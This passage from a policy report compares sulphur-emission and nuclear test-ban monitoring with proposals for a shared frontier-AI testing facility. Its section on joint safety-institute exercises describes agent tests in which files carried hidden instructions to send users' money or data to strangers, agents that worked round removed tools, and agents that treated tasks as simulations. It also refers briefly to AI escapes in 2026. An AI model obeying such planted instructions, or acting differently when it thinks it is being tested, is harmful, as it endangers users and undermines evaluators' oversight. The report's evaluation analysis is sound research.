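| Cheapest cuts | 60 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Cheapest cuts, and B pays A 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 60 |

The cheapest plan costs half as much as equal cuts, but A would pay 30 more under it and has no reason to accept it without compensation. B saves 90, so any payment from B to A between 30 and 90 leaves both countries better off. If B pays 60, each gains 30.

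A has an incentive to exaggerate its costs. If it claims that removing a unit costs 2, its 30 extra units appear to cost 60, and it can refuse any payment below that. Without independent cost data, B cannot tell that the claim is false. Where to make the cuts also depends on the wind. If only a quarter of A's sulphur lands on vulnerable soil but all of B's does, keeping one unit off that soil costs 4 in A and 3 in B, so B should make the cuts.

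Negotiators had planned a uniform 60% cut for the next sulphur protocol, according to *How Science and Policy Combined to Combat Air Pollution Problems* (Hordijk and Amann, 2007). Sample calculations with RAINS slowly persuaded them that targeted cuts would protect more land for less money. In 1992 they asked IIASA to compare a range of scenarios, and one of these, with minor alterations, became the basis of the protocol that governments signed in Oslo in 1994. That scenario would have reduced the share of ecosystems receiving more sulphur than their critical loads from about 30% in 1990 to 7%. Germany's target for 2000 was a cut of 83% from its 1980 level, while Britain's was 50% and Spain's 35%. Hordijk and Amann estimate the saving at several billion euros a year compared with the uniform plan.

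The protocol did not include payments like those in the example. Governments with targets for deep cuts had to accept that their industries might pay more than competitors abroad, which Hordijk and Amann describe as a hard step for negotiators. IIASA helped by going through the input data with each country and making them public. Delegates could also learn to run the model in a few hours and usually got an answer within minutes. IIASA's *The RAINS Model* credits the model with keeping negotiators away from minor scientific details. Hordijk and Amann both led the work on RAINS, though, and no delegate's account is included here to compare with theirs.

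### Nuclear explosions underground

The technical problems of monitoring a nuclear test ban were clear long before governments agreed on one. Richards and Zavales write in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* that the most important ones were discovered between 1958 and 1963. In the summer of 1958, experts from the Soviet bloc and the West met in Geneva for seven weeks and agreed that tests in the air or the sea were easy to detect, but that a deep underground test could be detected only through seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce.

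The British delegation proposed a network of 160 to 170 stations on land. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) reports that it would have identified 90% of earthquakes as strong as a five-kiloton explosion. Inspectors would have had to investigate the rest, with estimates ranging from 20 a year (Soviet) to 100 (American). Governments never built the network, and the 1963 treaty left underground tests legal.

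National figures were not always reliable. The United States carried out its first fully contained underground nuclear test, Rainier, in September 1957. The US Atomic Energy Commission announced that instruments had detected it no farther than 400 km away. After seismologists protested, the commission revised the distance to 3,700 km.

Experts continued to meet occasionally in Geneva. After one meeting in July 1973, two Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, decided that these gatherings would never produce anything concrete. They wanted a group with a mandate from governments that would work continuously on a fixed agenda. Sweden formally proposed one, and on 22 July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Ad Hoc Group of Scientific Experts. According to Johnson (2009), in *Unfinished Business*, a history of the test-ban talks, the non-nuclear and non-aligned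 states that insisted on the group also had a political motive, to answer opponents who called a ban on underground tests unverifiable.

The group met for four weeks a year for twenty years, under only two chairmen. For political reasons, it could study only seismology. Its first report, in March 1978, proposed a network of more than 50 stations, a system for exchanging data, and international centres to process the data. Each station would send a short summary of every signal, such as its arrival time and strength, and provide the full recording only on request. Short summaries suited the technology of the 1970s, when stations sent their bulletins by telex.

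*How Can Science Support a Process Towards a World Free of Nuclear Weapons?* (Dahlman, 2013), by the group's second chairman, describes the three global trials that followed.

| Trial | Participants | Data centres | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 75 stations in 37 countries | Moscow, Stockholm and Washington | First worldwide exchange of data summaries |
| 1991 | Similar to 1984 | The same three and Canberra | Digital data and direct computer links |
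| 1995–2000 | 60 countries, with 43 primary and 90 auxiliary stations | One, near Washington | Continuous data from the primary stations |

### What the experts had settled by 1994

Treaty talks opened in January 1994. The mandate, which the Acronym Institute published, required negotiators to take the group's work into account. The group had already drawn up a fairly complete plan for the seismic network, with about 50 primary stations sending data continuously, about 100 auxiliary stations sending it on request, and a single data centre. The final treaty specified 50 primary and 120 auxiliary stations. Those 170 stations are part of a monitoring system of 337 installations, so the group had prepared roughly half of the system, though it had not fixed where every station would go.

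The other half listens for sound in the oceans and the atmosphere and samples the air for radioactive particles and gases. Negotiators had to design it during the talks, although Dahlman says the seismic network served as a template. Peter Marshall, a British seismologist who had belonged to the group since 1976, led much of this work. His experts drew up six options for delegations to compare, and Johnson credits him with explaining the technical and financial choices so that delegations with few specialists could follow them.

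Despite the preparation, political disputes arose, even over seismology. In January 1996, when the network seemed nearly final, Russia demanded extra monitoring near the nuclear powers' test sites, and China objected. The United States brokered a settlement that moved one planned station from California to Nevada and another, in Kazakhstan, closer to the Chinese border. States also disagreed over who should interpret the data. The United States wanted the data centre only to list the events it detected, while many developing countries, which had few analysts of their own, wanted it to do more. As Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna explain in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, the treaty left judgements about possible violations to the member states, with the centre supplying data.

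Negotiators argued over questions that the experts could not settle, such as whether to ban even the smallest explosions, when inspectors could enter a country, and which states had to ratify before the treaty took effect. The final text required ratification by 44 listed states, including India, which had already declared that it would not sign. India blocked the text in Geneva, so the treaty's supporters took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3 in September 1996.

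The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has not entered into force. The US Senate voted against ratification in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Its monitoring system operates anyway, and detected the Indian and Pakistani explosions of 1998 and all six of North Korea's tests from 2006 to 2017.

### Did measurement cause agreement?

In both cases, governments that already wanted an agreement may simply have paid for the measurements they needed. The sulphur talks offer some evidence for this. *Use of the RAINS model in acid rain negotiations in Europe* notes that governments agreed on both the 1985 sulphur cut and the 1985 ozone convention without an integrated model. Ten governments had already promised one another a 30% cut in Ottawa in 1984, the same year the parties to the air pollution convention gave EMEP secure funding.

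The 1994 protocol is better evidence that measurement changed what governments agreed to, because they abandoned a uniform plan after seeing the calculations. This account comes from the model's developers, but the wide spread of national targets supports it. The effect on pollution is harder to establish. European sulphur emissions fell by more than 60% in twenty years, but Hordijk and Amann themselves attribute part of the reduction to changes in the energy supply. As early as 1991, analysts thought economic restructuring in eastern and western Europe could lower emissions significantly without any new treaty.

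Scientific findings can also change what governments want. West Germany resisted international cuts in sulphur emissions until reports in the early 1980s that its forests were dying, and then pressed other countries to make them. German scientists produced those reports, so the case is evidence for the influence of research in general rather than of a shared programme.

States' willingness to agree explains the nuclear case even less well, because governments paid for measurement long before they were ready to agree. From 1968, the United States financed a large seismic array in Norway, run by the research institute NORSAR. According to Ringdal and colleagues, Washington was particularly concerned about Soviet tests, so the array was useful to it with or without a treaty. The experts' group had its basic design by 1978, while the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain were negotiating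 a test ban. Those talks ended in 1980 without a treaty, and the final text came eighteen years after the design.

Johnson attributes the change mostly to politics. After the Cold War, verification was less divisive, and American negotiators stopped making demands that no system could meet. In her judgement the United States had obtained all its essential requirements, yet criticism of the monitoring system became a main argument against ratification in the Senate. Johnson had campaigned for a test ban and was not neutral, but an independent check also suggests that earlier doubts about detection were too strong. After the Cold War, researchers compared NORSAR's records with the American and Soviet lists of tests and found that NORSAR had recorded every one, according to the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO).

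A more modest claim is that the group's work allowed governments to move quickly once they were willing. The talks took less than three years, and many of the group's members went on to run the monitoring system. But negotiators designed the three non-seismic networks in the same period, with no comparable preparation. China disputed parts of those networks, including the sensors for radioactive gases, but the networks did not hold up the treaty. The talks may therefore not have needed twenty years of groundwork. Even so, Brazil and Norway were developing a proposal in 2024 for a similar UN group on verifying nuclear disarmament, according to VCDNP's *A Group of Scientific and Technical Experts on Nuclear Disarmament Verification* (2024).

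### What made these quantities measurable

Sulphur is measured in tonnes and explosions in kilotons, and these units mean the same in every country. Frontier AI has no such unit for the dangerous abilities that governments worry about most. Evaluators can count the tasks a model completes, but the result depends on the instructions, the software tools and the number of attempts they give it. Computing power is easier to measure, but two models trained with the same amount can differ greatly in ability.

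Sulphur and seismic waves also cross borders, so Norway could record a Soviet explosion or measure the acid in its own rain without permission from Moscow or Britain. Outsiders may notice the large amount of electricity used in a big AI training run, but they can infer little from it about the finished model's abilities. Until the model is released, they depend on the company for that information.

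Scientists could also check both systems against events that happened often. The experts' group could test its network on earthquakes, without needing a nuclear explosion, and the data centre in the third trial listed 99,212 events in about five years. EMEP could compare its model's predictions with measurements of rain. AI institutes can run many tests, but they have few well-documented cases of serious harm to compare the scores with. An institute can find that one model does better than another on a hacking test without knowing how much more damage it would cause in practice.

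The scientists also had the advantage of measuring something stable. Seismic waves travelled through the Earth the same way in 1996 as in 1978, so the group's original design was still usable, whereas tests for AI models go out of date far sooner.

Governments can meet one of the conditions, which is agreement on measurement conventions. Both systems depended partly on such conventions. The test-ban negotiators designed their network around a one-kiloton explosion because they wanted good detection at a reasonable cost, and Marshall had to reassure delegations that this did not make smaller tests legal. Critical loads likewise depend on a decision about how much damage counts. AI safety institutes could agree on a set of tasks, the tools a model may use and the number of attempts. Their results would then be comparable across countries, even before anyone knew what a given score implied about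 the risk.

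## What a shared scientific facility for frontier AI would do

The AI safety institutes have begun to agree on test conditions, as the scientists behind the sulphur and seismic networks once did. Their network has run three joint testing exercises since November 2024. A shared facility would do this work all year, with a permanent team and its own machines. The exercises are the best evidence so far of what such a facility would improve.

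### The joint exercises

The network ran its pilot exercise in November 2024, the month it launched. Experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes led the tests of Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights Meta had published. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) describes the next exercise, in February 2025, which tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages.

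The network published the largest exercise on 17 July 2025 to accompany its meeting in Vancouver (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network*, 2025). It tested AI agents, which are models that plan and use software tools to carry out a task. Seah, Zheng and colleagues published the full report, *International Joint Testing Exercise*, in 2026. American officials attended the Vancouver meeting, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, but the report does not list the United States as a participant. The US institute contributed indirectly, because the hacking tests used its version of a public set of puzzles.

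| Exercise | Institutes | Models | Tasks and languages | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Led by the US, the UK and Singapore | One, openly available | General knowledge, faithfulness to a supplied text, use of several languages | A trial of method |
| February 2025 | Led by Singapore, Japan and the UK, with Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea | Two, openly available | Over 6,000 translated prompts about crime, privacy and other harms, in ten languages | Safe answers in up to 99% of cases |
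| July 2025, leaks and fraud | Led by Singapore, with the same nine participants | One proprietary, one openly available | 158 tasks in nine languages | Safe conduct in 46% of cases for the proprietary model and 23% for the open one |
| July 2025, hacking | Led by the UK; the EU and Australia also ran tests | Two, openly available | 119 puzzles | Success on 57–68% of the easier set and 8–11% of the harder one |

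The July 2025 tasks on leaks and fraud came in three forms. In some, the user asked the agent outright to do something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. In others, the request was harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money or private data to a stranger. In the rest, the request was harmless but carried a risk the agent had to notice, such as a password in one of a batch of tweets it was asked to post. The institutes translated the English tasks into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu.

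The low scores partly reflect incompetence, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or couldn't use the tools well enough to complete one. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks failed during execution. The overall rate of safe conduct was slightly higher in English than in the other languages, at about 40%, but only because of the proprietary model.

The exercise is weaker evidence on whether two institutes would get the same answer. Singapore ran the main tests on leaks and fraud, and the other institutes translated tasks and marked the results in their own languages. So the gap between the results in, say, Telugu and French reflects differences in translation and marking as well as the model's behaviour. In some tasks, a translator had changed the name of a tool in the instructions but not in the tool itself, and the agent failed for that reason alone.

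In the hacking tests, the UK, the EU and Australia started from a common baseline and each changed different settings. Their joint statistical analysis compared the settings but had no term for the institute that ran the test. Seah and colleagues did not name the models, so outsiders cannot repeat the tests on the same models.

The network does not seem to have held a fourth exercise in 2026. It worked on written guidance instead. In February its members announced that they had agreed on principles for the objectives, transparency and reproducibility of evaluations, according to MLex's *Global AI safety institutes share consensus and questions on AI evaluations* (2026). The best-practice document followed in Seoul. Pairs of institutes also work together. Singapore AISI and its South Korean counterpart gave agents 12 routine office and customer-service tasks and found that an agent could complete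 a task correctly and still mishandle the data.

### How two careful laboratories can disagree

Chance alone can produce a large gap between two institutes. Suppose that a model succeeds at half of all tasks of some kind, and an institute tests it on 100 of them. The standard error, which measures how far a result typically strays by luck, is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points.

If a second institute tests the same model on 100 other tasks, the standard error of the difference between the two scores is √2 × 5, or about 7.07 points. In 95% of such comparisons, the scores will differ by at most 1.96 × 7.07, or about 14 points. One institute could report 43% and the other 57% without either having made a mistake. Each would need about 770 tasks to reduce that margin to 5 points.

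Using the same tasks removes chance differences in which tasks are picked, but the model's own inconsistency remains, and it is considerable. In the hacking tests, one model solved 45 of the 79 easier puzzles on some attempts but not on others, and the other model did so on 39. For example, if a model has an even chance of solving 50 of 100 shared tasks and always gets the same result on the other 50, the 14-point margin shrinks to about 10. If each institute also makes ten attempts at every task and averages them, it shrinks to about 3. The tests on leaks and fraud relied on a single run for each model and language, so small gaps between languages mean little.

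More attempts do not remove differences that come from method. Several choices of method mattered in the July 2025 exercise, to very different degrees:

- **Prompting.** When testers reworded the instructions, one model's score on the easier puzzles fell from 56.5% to 50.8% and the other's from 67.5% to 62.0%. The joint statistical analysis found no significant effect of prompts overall, so some of this may be chance.
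- **Randomness.** Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more varied, lowered one model's scores and left the other's almost unchanged. The second model also had other settings that limited variety. Two institutes that both report a temperature of 1.0 may therefore still be running different tests.
- **Tools.** When testers took away one of the agents' programming tools, the agents usually found a way round, for example by running Python through another tool. Scores fell only slightly, but on the easier puzzles one model used 120 times as much text to get there.
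- **Budget.** One model reached its text limit on about 81% of the harder puzzles that it failed. An institute might conclude that a larger budget would reveal more ability, but doubling the limit made almost no difference.

Scoring probably matters more than any of these. The institutes had two other AI models judge the agents' conduct and compared their verdicts with those of human markers. Depending on the language, one judge disagreed with the humans on 15–36% of tasks and the other on 23–41%, mostly because the judges were more lenient. If an agent began a malicious task and then paused to ask a question, the humans marked it as a failure, but a judge sometimes passed it because the harm was incomplete. If humans pass an agent on 40 tasks out of 100 and a judge disagrees on 25, always in the agent's favour, the judge's score is 65% instead of 40%, a far larger gap than chance would normally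 produce. Humans also need to agree with each other. The testers had to decide, for instance, whether an agent does wrong if it sends a doctor a patient's data with the name still attached.

A permanent team could reduce these differences in ways that an occasional exercise cannot. It could keep a few reference models unchanged for years and run every new test on them, so that members could tell whether a lower score came from a harder test or a weaker model. It could also keep a common set of secret tasks. Canada's institute argued in 2026 that evaluators should publish their aims and methods but withhold sensitive material such as cyber tasks, partly because, as UK AISI reported, published tasks can end up in developers' training data. National institutes can share secret tasks too, but each additional copy makes a leak more likely.

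None of this work requires a large building. The institutes ran three exercises without one, and in the hacking tests they used ordinary cloud-style computing to find that about five attempts per task was the useful number. The argument for a facility has to rest on continuity, secrecy and access to non-public models. All of the network's joint tests used either openly available models or unnamed proprietary ones, and there is no sign that it has jointly tested an unreleased frontier model.

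### Laboratories that study models

Proposals for a permanent facility differ most in whether it would study models or build them. *Enhancing International Cooperation in AI Research* (Zhang, Lawrence and colleagues, 2022) sets out a Stanford University plan for a Multilateral AI Research Institute. Chatham House has examined the idea of an AI safety research body modelled on CERN. Another design follows the high-containment laboratories where biologists handle dangerous viruses. Wallsten proposes a small institute that would study governments and companies, not models. The most ambitious plan, *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), comes from an Oxford-led group that wants middle-sized countries to build frontier models together.

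| Proposal | Main work | Governance | Cost | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilateral AI Research Institute | Basic and applied research, research on governance, fellowships | A US university runs it, member governments set broad priorities and academics choose projects | No total; members pay according to their means | Commercial cloud first, its own machines later |
| CERN-like safety body | Safety tests, auditing tools, datasets | A council of states with one vote each, if it copies CERN | No total | Its own data centre, plus access to companies' models |
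| High-containment laboratory | Tests of dangerous abilities in isolation | Joint security rules and control of access | Mainly security and isolated machines | On site, cut off from outside networks |
| Wallsten's institute | Analysis of incentives and institutions | Its own board, with an endowment that donors cannot withdraw | About $12 million a year | None |
| Multinational development partnership | Building frontier models | States oversee, appointed managers run it | Tens of billions of dollars in infrastructure | Pooled public and private data centres |

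Zhang and colleagues wrote six months before ChatGPT's release, and their institute would serve AI research in general. Its most useful feature for a permanent forum is the founding agreement, in which members would settle the rules on data sharing, intellectual property and security once, so that new projects could start without renegotiating them. Zhang and colleagues also expected the institute to develop international norms, which they considered one of its most important contributions. The institute would therefore combine research and norm-setting, but only among "like-minded" democracies, and the norms would not be binding.

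The design depends heavily on the US government, which would pay the start-up costs, select the initial members and probably appoint the chair. This was meant to get the institute running quickly, but a joint institute that relied on one government could suffer the same fate as the US AI safety institute. The cost is also hard to estimate. Zhang and colleagues mention existing American institutes that receive up to $4 million a year each, and a national accelerator laboratory at Stanford that received $1.73 billion over five years.

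A CERN-like body for safety would produce things that companies have little reason to pay for, such as public benchmarks, auditing tools and data for detecting bias. Chatham House also thought it might offer researchers an alternative to jobs in the big companies. But like the Safety Project that Ho and colleagues described, it would rely on companies for the most capable models. If they gave it access late, its scientists would be studying outdated models, and good researchers might not want to work there. Some of the best safety research may also need daily contact with the teams that train the models. Even a well-equipped laboratory would miss harms that appear only when people use a system.

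A high-containment laboratory would instead address the danger of the tests themselves. Biologists sort microbes into four safety levels, and at the highest they work in sealed suits behind airlocks. The equivalent for AI would be a site where evaluators test a model's hacking abilities on machines with no connection to the outside. According to Chatham House, Ian Hogarth, as chair of the UK's institute, argued more broadly for an international institution that would do AI research in a controlled, centralised environment. The escapes of 2026 have made the idea more attractive.

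The comparison with biology is weak in two ways. Biologists usually know roughly how dangerous a virus is before they choose the safety level, whereas evaluators test a new model partly to learn how dangerous it is. A sealed laboratory may also distort the results. The July 2025 tests on leaks and fraud used only simulated tools, to prevent real harm. In at least two English tasks for one model and five for the other, the agent's output treated the situation as a simulation. One agent, asked to invent an identity and apply for a US social security number, did so while describing the task as an exercise. Evaluators cannot easily tell whether it would have refused a request that looked real. A containment laboratory would need convincing replicas of the internet, which are expensive to build and keep up to date.

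Wallsten avoids all these difficulties by giving up laboratory work. Scholars at his proposed institute would assess every year whether companies' safety frameworks actually restrain them, and would establish shared facts after an incident. They would work far from any capital, and if their research had informed no policy decision after five years, he would revise the design or close the institute. However, they could not check what a company claimed about its model. The network's institutes could do that, so the two are better seen as partners than as rivals.

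### Laboratories that build models

Abecassis and colleagues argue that countries can train a model together and split a cost that none could pay alone, because training costs the same however many people use the model. The cost of running a model grows with the number of users, and each country can pay for its own use. The researchers estimate that the largest training run of 2025 cost $480 million and expect the largest run of 2028 to cost $6.6 billion, because costs have been growing about 2.4-fold a year. They expect the cost of the leading computer cluster to rise from $3 billion to about $20.6 billion over the same period. They warn that the underlying estimates are unreliable, and some forecasts they cite are many times higher.

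Their partners would be countries with strong research but too little money or computing power to compete alone, which they call "bridge powers". In October 2025 the United States had computing power equal to about 1,079,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and China about 231,000. The other G7 countries had 79,000 between them. The European Union plans five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. These would narrow the current gap considerably, but the United States will also add computing power by then. Most of the gigafactories' chips would come from American companies, so a partnership meant to reduce dependence on the United States would depend on American export policy from the start.

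The paper also gives an optimistic estimate of the available talent. By its calculation, 87 of the 100 most cited machine learning researchers either work outside the United States and China or come from outside them. That figure includes people such as a Canadian working in California, so it is an upper limit on whom the partnership could attract and gives little indication of how many would move.

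A facility that builds models creates rivalry because it gives its members something that others lack. Abecassis and colleagues expect the partnership to strengthen members' economies and military capabilities, and to give them more influence when the United States and China write the rules. These aims are legitimate, but they make the facility a competitor, so neither country could treat its scientists as neutral judges of a safety test. A facility that only tests models could admit rivals more easily, because safety tests are useful to everyone and give no one a new weapon.

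A shared facility would add one more set of frontier model weights that could be stolen, and a partnership with several core sites and many governments would give more people access than a single company does. The best closed models have reportedly passed the thresholds at which companies apply strong security, so a successful partnership would have to guard its own models just as closely. It would then have to refuse either some of the benefits to outsiders or the weights to some of its members.

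They answer that the partnership would compete on different terms. It would have no shareholders to satisfy and could specialise in reliable systems for hospitals, governments and other careful customers. Its success might push companies to improve their own systems. A group of states with different interests would also find it harder than a single government to hoard the technology. These incentives are plausible but depend on the partnership staying slightly behind in the race or outside it. If members decided that their security required a model as capable as the American ones, they would face the same pressure to cut corners as other developers.

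Testing AI models overlaps somewhat with building them. To test a model well, evaluators have to bring out its full ability, and the methods they develop for this can make models more useful to anyone, including attackers. Some safety research also involves training models, though usually smaller ones. The facility's charter could cap the computing power used for a single training run, so that scientists could study how models come to misbehave without the facility competing to build frontier models.

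### CERN as a model

Most proposals borrow their name or prestige from CERN, which European governments founded in 1954 to do physics that none of them could afford alone. Wallsten cites a count of fourteen "CERN for AI" proposals. CERN had 23 member states when Chatham House wrote about it, and Estonia and Slovenia have joined since. Each member state sends two delegates to CERN's council, one for its government and one for science, but has only one vote. Most decisions need a simple majority, so no single member can block them.

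CERN's founding convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results or make them generally available. These rules suit particle physics because a discovery about the Higgs boson keeps its value when published, and no company would have built the collider for profit. In frontier AI, however, companies already own the machines, and some test results would help attackers. An AI facility could publish its methods and summary findings but would have to keep some of its work secret, and it would need security staff and access rules that CERN does not have.

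CERN also has no regulatory role, even over accelerators or radiation, and its council governs only the laboratory. A permanent forum that wants science to inform regulation can learn from CERN how states share instruments, but not how to use research in making rules. The lack of a regulatory role contributed to CERN's success, because governments had little reason to fight over findings that did not oblige them to act.

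A shared AI facility would also differ from CERN in cost. CERN's annual budget is roughly 1.2 to 1.4 billion Swiss francs, and members contribute in proportion to their national income. Its Large Hadron Collider cost an estimated $4.75 billion to build, according to Zhang and colleagues. That is less than the $5.7 billion that Abecassis and colleagues projected for the leading AI cluster of 2026. The collider has served physicists since 2008, whereas AI chips become outdated within a few years.

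Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026 (Tom's Hardware, 2026). That is about $2 billion a day, which is more than CERN spends in a year. Much of it pays for data centres that serve customers, so the total overstates the cost of developing a frontier model. Still, a facility on CERN's budget could not build frontier models for long. The most detailed "CERN for AI" plan, from the Centre for Future Generations, asks for 3,000 staff and €35 billion, as Wallsten notes. The money is more than twenty years of CERN's budget. A testing facility would cost much less, and ten countries could easily share the cost of one several times the size of the UK's institute.

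CERN's dealings with Russia show how far shared science can survive a political break. CERN scientists worked with Soviet colleagues during the Cold War, and Russian institutes later helped build the collider. In March 2022, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the council suspended Russia's observer status. It then let the cooperation agreement lapse on 30 November 2024, and several hundred researchers at Russian institutes lost access. But the council kept, over Ukraine's objections, its agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, an international organisation in Dubna, Russia.

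The separation was painful but manageable, partly because CERN had no secrets for departing physicists to take home. If a state left a joint AI facility, the staff it withdrew might know the secret test tasks, the weak points of companies' models and the building's security arrangements. The founding agreement would need to set out who loses access, how quickly, and which tests the remaining members would have to replace.

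## How working together continuously can bring national rules closer

A test result from a shared facility matters to a company only if officials in some country act on it. Supporters of a permanent forum expect this to happen through a chain with four links:

- Experts from different countries work together often enough to adopt common methods.
- They go home and give their governments similar advice.
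- The governments write that advice into law or into their regulators' working practice.
- The resulting rules fit together, so that one set of evidence satisfies several regulators.

National rules need not be identical. If Japan and Canada use the same test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons, a company can run it once and compare the result with each country's own limit.

### Scientists around the Mediterranean

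Peter Haas, an American political scientist, developed the idea of an epistemic community to explain how experts influence several governments at once. Members of such a community share values, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy they want governments to adopt. Most AI researchers meet only part of this definition, because they share standards of evidence but disagree about how dangerous the technology is and what governments should do about it.

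Dunlop (2011) explains that Haas designed the concept of epistemic communities for decisions that are technically complex and uncertain. Ministers who do not understand a problem ask experts for help. Some of these experts take posts in ministries, where they keep shaping policy after the minister who first consulted them has left.

His main case was the Mediterranean. In 1975 sixteen coastal states, including Israel and some of its Arab neighbours, adopted a plan to clean up the sea. Algeria and other developing countries suspected that pollution controls would hold back their industry. The UN Environment Programme gave laboratories around the coast instruments and training, and scientists from rival countries began to measure pollution with common methods. The agreements of 1976 covered dumping from ships and oil emergencies. In 1980 the states widened the rules with a protocol on pollution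 from land, which was a larger source and far more expensive to control.

In *Saving the Mediterranean* (1990), Haas argued that experts were responsible for much of this. Algeria and Egypt moved from doubt to support as marine scientists and environmental officials gained influence in their administrations, while countries where such people had little influence did less. Haas thought the power of France, the strongest state on the coast, was a poor alternative explanation, because the controls grew stricter while French dominance in the region was declining.

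This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from only one sea. A government that already cares about pollution is more likely to hire marine scientists, so their rise may partly result from the change in policy. Haas's account also mainly explains how the plan came about. Frantzi and Lovett, in *Is science the driving force in the operation of environmental regimes?*, treat its later operation as a separate question. This is sensible because a network that helps to found a regime can lose influence once ministries run it. Forty years after the plan's launch, Balsiger, Cugusi and VanDeveer considered the concept still highly relevant and widely used, but its wide use doesn't show that it is right.

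### Whether states that meet often grow alike

Bearce and Bondanella (2007) looked for the same effect worldwide in *Intergovernmental Organizations, Socialization, and Member-State Interest Convergence*. They used votes in the UN General Assembly to measure how similar the positions of pairs of governments were, and counted the organisations with working structures that both states belonged to. Governments with more shared memberships moved closer in their positions over time. The result held in a global sample and in regional ones, and it fitted slow persuasion better than a quick effect of new information.

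Bearce and Bondanella claim strong statistical support, but studies like theirs have so many observations that even a tiny effect can be statistically significant. For example, 150 states form 11,175 pairs, which gives 335,250 observations over thirty years of annual data. If those observations were independent, a correlation of only 0.01 would be nearly six standard errors from zero, yet it would account for one ten-thousandth of the variation. The finding is therefore better evidence that shared membership has some effect than that the effect is large.

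UN votes are also an imperfect measure of what governments want, because how often two states agree depends partly on which issues come to a vote. Suppose two states disagree on every resolution about one conflict and agree on everything else. If that conflict takes up 10 of 50 votes one year and 20 of 50 the next, their agreement falls from 80% to 60% although neither has changed its mind. Bailey, Strezhnev and Voeten made this criticism of similarity scores in 2017. Causation may run the other way too, because states tend to join organisations whose members already think as they do.

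Governments' annual speeches at the UN avoid some of these problems because states do not coordinate them. Analysis of the speeches suggests that EU membership brings countries' positions closer, even after allowing for candidates' incentives to align their positions before they join. But the EU has a court, a parliament and a common budget, so it is a poor guide to what a testing forum could do.

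If persuasion brings states' positions closer, the amount of contact between them should matter. Bondanella (2009), in *Intergovernmental Organizations and the Determinants of Member State Interest Convergence*, asked which features of organisations bring members' interests together. The same author, publishing as Taninchev (2015), proposed in *Intergovernmental Organizations, Interaction, and Member State Interest Convergence* that organisations do this more when people from different states interact more, because they have more chances to persuade one another. On this theory, a staffed forum should bring interests closer than a yearly summit would. Yet the United States and China have sat together in the UN, the WTO and the G20 for decades, and their leaders still take opposite positions on global AI rules.

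None of these studies measured laws. A government can vote more like its partners at the UN without changing its regulations. Better evidence about rules comes from comparing what regulators required at home after working together for years.

### Bank supervisors in Basel

In June 1974 the German bank Herstatt failed during a day's currency trading, and foreign banks that had already paid it lost their money. By the end of that year, the central banks of ten leading economies had set up a committee of bank supervisors in Basel, Switzerland. The Basel Committee has a permanent secretariat but no legal power, so its standards take effect only when countries adopt them.

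Its best-known standard came in July 1988, more than thirteen years after its first meeting. Banks had to hold capital, meaning mainly shareholders' money that can absorb losses, worth at least 8% of their assets, after weighting each asset by its risk. The required capital is

capital = 8% × risk weight × amount lent.

A $100 million loan to a company had a weight of 100%, so the bank needed $8 million of capital. The same amount lent as home mortgages had a weight of 50% and needed $4 million. A loan to the government of an OECD country had a weight of zero. Members had until the end of 1992 to comply, and almost every country with international banks eventually introduced the standard.

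The Basel rules made the definition of bank capital, the risk weights and the minimum ratio uniform, but banks could still calculate their ratios differently. Later versions let large banks estimate risk with their own models, and in 2013 the Basel Committee compared how 32 banking groups rated the same borrowers. For some banks, the differences would have moved a reported capital ratio of 10% by as much as two percentage points in either direction, though for most the change was less than one point. AI evaluators who agree on a common limit but leave scoring to each institute can expect similar differences.

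It is doubtful that this case supports Haas. Ethan Kapstein examined it in 1992, in a journal issue that Haas edited, and concluded that the central bankers were not an epistemic community because they had no agreed theory of how much capital a bank needs. In his account, the decisive step was a deal between the United States and Britain in January 1987. Other governments had good reason to settle because foreign banks could hardly avoid New York and London. But the committee already existed, and the two governments used it to turn their deal into a general standard within eighteen months.

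The Basel Committee consisted entirely of rich countries until 2009, when China, India, Brazil and others joined after the financial crisis. Many countries outside the Committee had long since copied its rules. The rules put some of those countries at a disadvantage, because banks generally needed more capital to lend to a government outside the OECD than to one inside it.

### Drug regulators and drug companies

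Before 1990 a company that wanted to sell a new medicine in Europe, Japan and the United States often had to repeat tests on animals and patients, because each regulator wanted them done differently. That year the three regulators and the three regions' industry associations founded what is now the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). It writes guidelines on how to test medicines, in five steps:

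1. A working group of experts from regulators and industry drafts a technical document and seeks consensus on it.
2. The members confirm the consensus, and the regulators turn the document into a draft guideline.
3. Each regulator consults the public in its own region, and the experts revise the draft.
4. The regulators adopt the final guideline.
5. Each regulator puts it into effect under its own law.

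Companies help to write the text, but only regulators adopt it. Members also agree on a topic before the work starts, which gives industry a say in what the experts discuss.

The Council's most visible product is a common format for applications to sell a drug. The members agreed on it in November 2000, ten years after the founding, and it became compulsory in Europe and Japan in 2003. Four of its five parts are the same everywhere, and the other contains whatever the local regulator requires. The members also agreed on how to run clinical trials, how long to test drugs on animals and how to check that a medicine does not decay on the shelf.

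Regulators still decide for themselves whether to approve a drug, but they now usually reach the same answer. Kashoki and colleagues compared American and European decisions on 107 applications from 2014 to 2016 and found that 98% of the final decisions agreed. This fits the idea that common evidence leads to similar decisions. However, the two agencies might have agreed nearly as often without common guidelines, and nobody has a comparable figure from before 1990.

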